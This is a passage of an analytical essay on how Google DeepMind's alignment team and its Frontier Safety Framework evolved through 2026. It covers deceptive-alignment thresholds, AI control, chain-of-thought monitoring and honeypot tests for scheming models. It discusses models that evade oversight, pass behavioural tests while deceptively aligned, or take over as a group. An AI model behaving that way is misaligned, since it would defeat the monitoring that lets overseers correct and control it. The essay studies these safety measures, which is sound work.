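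| 3.1, April 2026 | Level 1 returns under the name "Stealth and Situational Awareness", and Level 2 disappears | Regular assessments of the remaining risk, with more safeguards if it is unacceptable |

In Version 1.0, a model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. A power-seeking system would do something similar, but the company treated autonomy as an ability that people might misuse. Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped autonomy as a separate category because the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk.

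A model reaches Level 1 if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that the company cannot rule out that it would seriously undermine human control if no further precautions were taken. The company's answer was to have an automated monitor read the model's chain of thought. A model reaches Level 2 if the company cannot rule this out even with the monitor running, and the company had no remedy for that level.

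In the policy, "deceptive alignment" meant any case in which an AI purposefully undermines human control. In 2022 the team had used the term more narrowly, only for systems that feign good behaviour in training. A model that openly disabled its monitor would meet the company's definition but not the team's. Google DeepMind also wrote that it was expressing no opinion on how likely deceptive alignment was. The new section therefore shows that the company had begun to prepare for the danger, but not that it shared the team's expectations.

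Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September, was weaker in several ways. It called monitoring one possible mitigation for a model at Level 1, whereas in February the company had called it "an effective mitigation". The section no longer asked developers to show that a model would be safe even if it were trying to undermine control. But the company could now consider misalignment when it assessed models that speed up AI research, including models it used only internally on a large scale.

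In April 2026 Google DeepMind combined misalignment with AI research in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It also gave the old Level 1 practical consequences by requiring regular risk assessments for any model that reaches it, including assessments of high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. But the company now treats the level as a sign of "significant" harm, one grade below "severe". It reserves its strongest precautions for models that greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research.

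The loss of the old Level 2 matters because it was the only level defined by the failure of monitoring. The new rules also let the company accept a model at the lower level if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Behavioural tests alone could not justify that judgement, because a deceptively aligned system would try to pass them.

Version 2.0 also warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 omits this warning but still states that the precautions will protect society only if all relevant companies provide similar protection. That statement is close to the respondents' view that safety depends on cooperation among developers, although a company policy cannot bring about that cooperation.

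### The expected pace of progress

In 2022 the team listed smooth progress as a crux on which members disagreed. Three years later, Shah and colleagues made it an assumption of their plan. They also saw nothing in current methods that would stop AI at human ability. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful systems by 2030, and that progress would accelerate because AI systems could do research that produces more and better AI systems, which would then do still more research.

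Progress can accelerate rapidly and still be smooth, because the authors measure smoothness against the inputs to AI, such as computing power and research effort. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenfold increase in these inputs always brings the same moderate gain. If human researchers need three years to achieve that increase and automated ones need three months, automation makes progress twelve times faster, but each tenfold increase still brings the same gain. One respondent made the same distinction in 2022.

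The authors' plan depends on smooth progress. They wrote that if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. With smaller steps, they can test each method on one generation of models before relying on it for the next. They thought progress so far did not look discontinuous enough to rule out this approach. Krakovna and Varma, who had both written about the sharp left turn, signed the paper, but they could have planned around smooth progress while still thinking a jump was possible.

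The plan also has an upper limit. It covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. It also leaves out goal drift, although the team's best idea in November 2022 for surviving a sharp left turn depended on a model preserving its goals. Yudkowsky's hardest cases concern systems beyond this limit, so the plan addresses them only if weaker, aligned systems can help people prepare for stronger ones.

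The team had meanwhile given up one way of anticipating sudden changes. In March 2023 its projects included predicting transitions such as grokking, in which a network abruptly becomes good at new examples long after mastering its training examples. The researchers later explained why this happens and used the explanation to correctly predict several new effects. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in 2024 that the hope of using such understanding to improve safety methods had mostly failed, and that the team would not invest more in this kind of work.

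By July 2026 the team was also preparing for the possibility that near-future Gemini models would themselves drive AI research. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had worked with Epoch on the method behind its Capabilities Index mainly to detect any acceleration in AI progress.

### From shaping training to containing failures

In March 2023, the speaker described training as a path through a space of possible models that by default ends at a highly capable, misaligned one. The team hoped to find a turning point on that path, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and steer from there towards an aligned model. Its methods were meant to work before training produced a misaligned superintelligence, so they would not need to withstand one.

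The team's biggest bets were on better oversight, interpretability and tests of what models can do. Its 2024 summary named the same three, but Shah, Farquhar and Dragan conceded that these "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". They wrote that even perfect oversight might not be enough, because a system could behave differently in new conditions, as in the team's experiments on goal misgeneralization. They were already revising the whole approach, and the 2025 plan came out eight months after the summary was first published.

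That plan has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model by improving the feedback people can give and working out which situations the training has to cover. These tasks correspond to specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, the two causes in the review.

In case this fails, developers also treat the model as an employee who may be working against them, so they limit what it can access and monitor what it does. Researchers call this approach AI control. It is meant to prevent severe harm even if nobody notices that the model is misaligned, as in the consensus threat model. Control was not a main part of the strategy in 2023, so its addition shows that the team had changed its view of what a sufficient plan should contain.

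The authors also warn against training a model on the monitor's verdicts, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in argument 27. In March 2023 the team had wanted to deliberately train models against its own detection methods, to see whether the models would learn to evade those methods through deception and to show decision-makers the result. Such an experiment is still compatible with keeping the monitor out of ordinary training.

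The team also changed its view of AI as a research assistant. In 2023 the speaker contrasted the team with OpenAI, which planned to rely heavily on AI tools for alignment research. The speaker expected other people to build such tools. The 2025 plan assumes that progress could accelerate and that people alone might not react in time, so it allows for AI to take over more of the safety work.

Shah and Farquhar describe the team in 2026 as "fully in the midgame" and more concerned with getting its methods into Google's products. It used to avoid work on the alignment of current Gemini models, which took a great deal of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now has a group for this, called Deep Alignment. The two authors give several reasons:

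- Current models are probably similar enough to the ones that will accelerate AI research for progress on them to carry over.
- Choices made now may affect later models, as with the habit of reasoning in readable language.
- If AI research is automated soon, the models that do it will be close relatives of today's.

This is the clearest change of view in any of the later statements, because Shah led the team throughout and the authors call it a change of approach. The team also pulled back from sparse autoencoders because of disappointing experiments. Monitoring a model's chain of thought has become much more important to the team. Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on control if models stop reasoning in text that people can follow. They say the team has begun to carry out this part of the plan, working with Google's security staff to build monitors into agents that the company uses internally.

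### How confident the team has been

The March 2023 talk sounded more hopeful than the survey seven months earlier, but this is poor evidence that anyone had become more hopeful. The speaker explained that the talk reflected the thinking behind the team's plan, while the survey reflected the average respondent. In the talk, the speaker rejected the claims that the world cannot cooperate to avoid or slow down AGI and that corrigibility is unsolvable, and called interpretability possible though probably very hard. In the survey, three of the four people who commented on cooperation were unsure.

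The speaker also thought the contest was "skewed in our favour" during training, because developers can start again, choose everything the model sees, and try to examine and change its beliefs and goals. When a reader asked for the reasoning, the speaker acknowledged that the model has the advantage of only having to win once. Another participant doubted that this was a straightforward advantage, because they expected many AI systems that could take over together but not individually. If that is right, a single misaligned system could not take over alone, but a group with the same fault still might.

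Looking back at the survey, Krakovna guessed that the team's agreement with Yudkowsky's arguments had probably stayed about the same or fallen somewhat. She was more optimistic about global cooperation than a year earlier, because many people had publicly acknowledged the risks in 2023 and governance had progressed. Developers had also begun to design specific tests for dangerous abilities, though she did not yet know how well these worked. The team had grown considerably, so its average agreement could have fallen even if none of the original eight had changed their minds.

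The later documents give little to compare with her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, since neither summary of the team's work includes a probability. Shah and colleagues argue in the 2025 plan that people have to prepare for severe risks before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them, so the effort spent on a danger is a poor measure of how likely they think it is.

The 2026 summary gives more detail on what the team thinks it can detect. Shah and Farquhar think tests that would expose a deceptively aligned model are hugely important but very hard to build. The team has instead made "honeypot" tests, which use real situations from a model's deployment to give it an opportunity for sabotage that hardly any aligned model would take. Shah and Farquhar think these tests may catch early schemers but would probably miss very competent ones.
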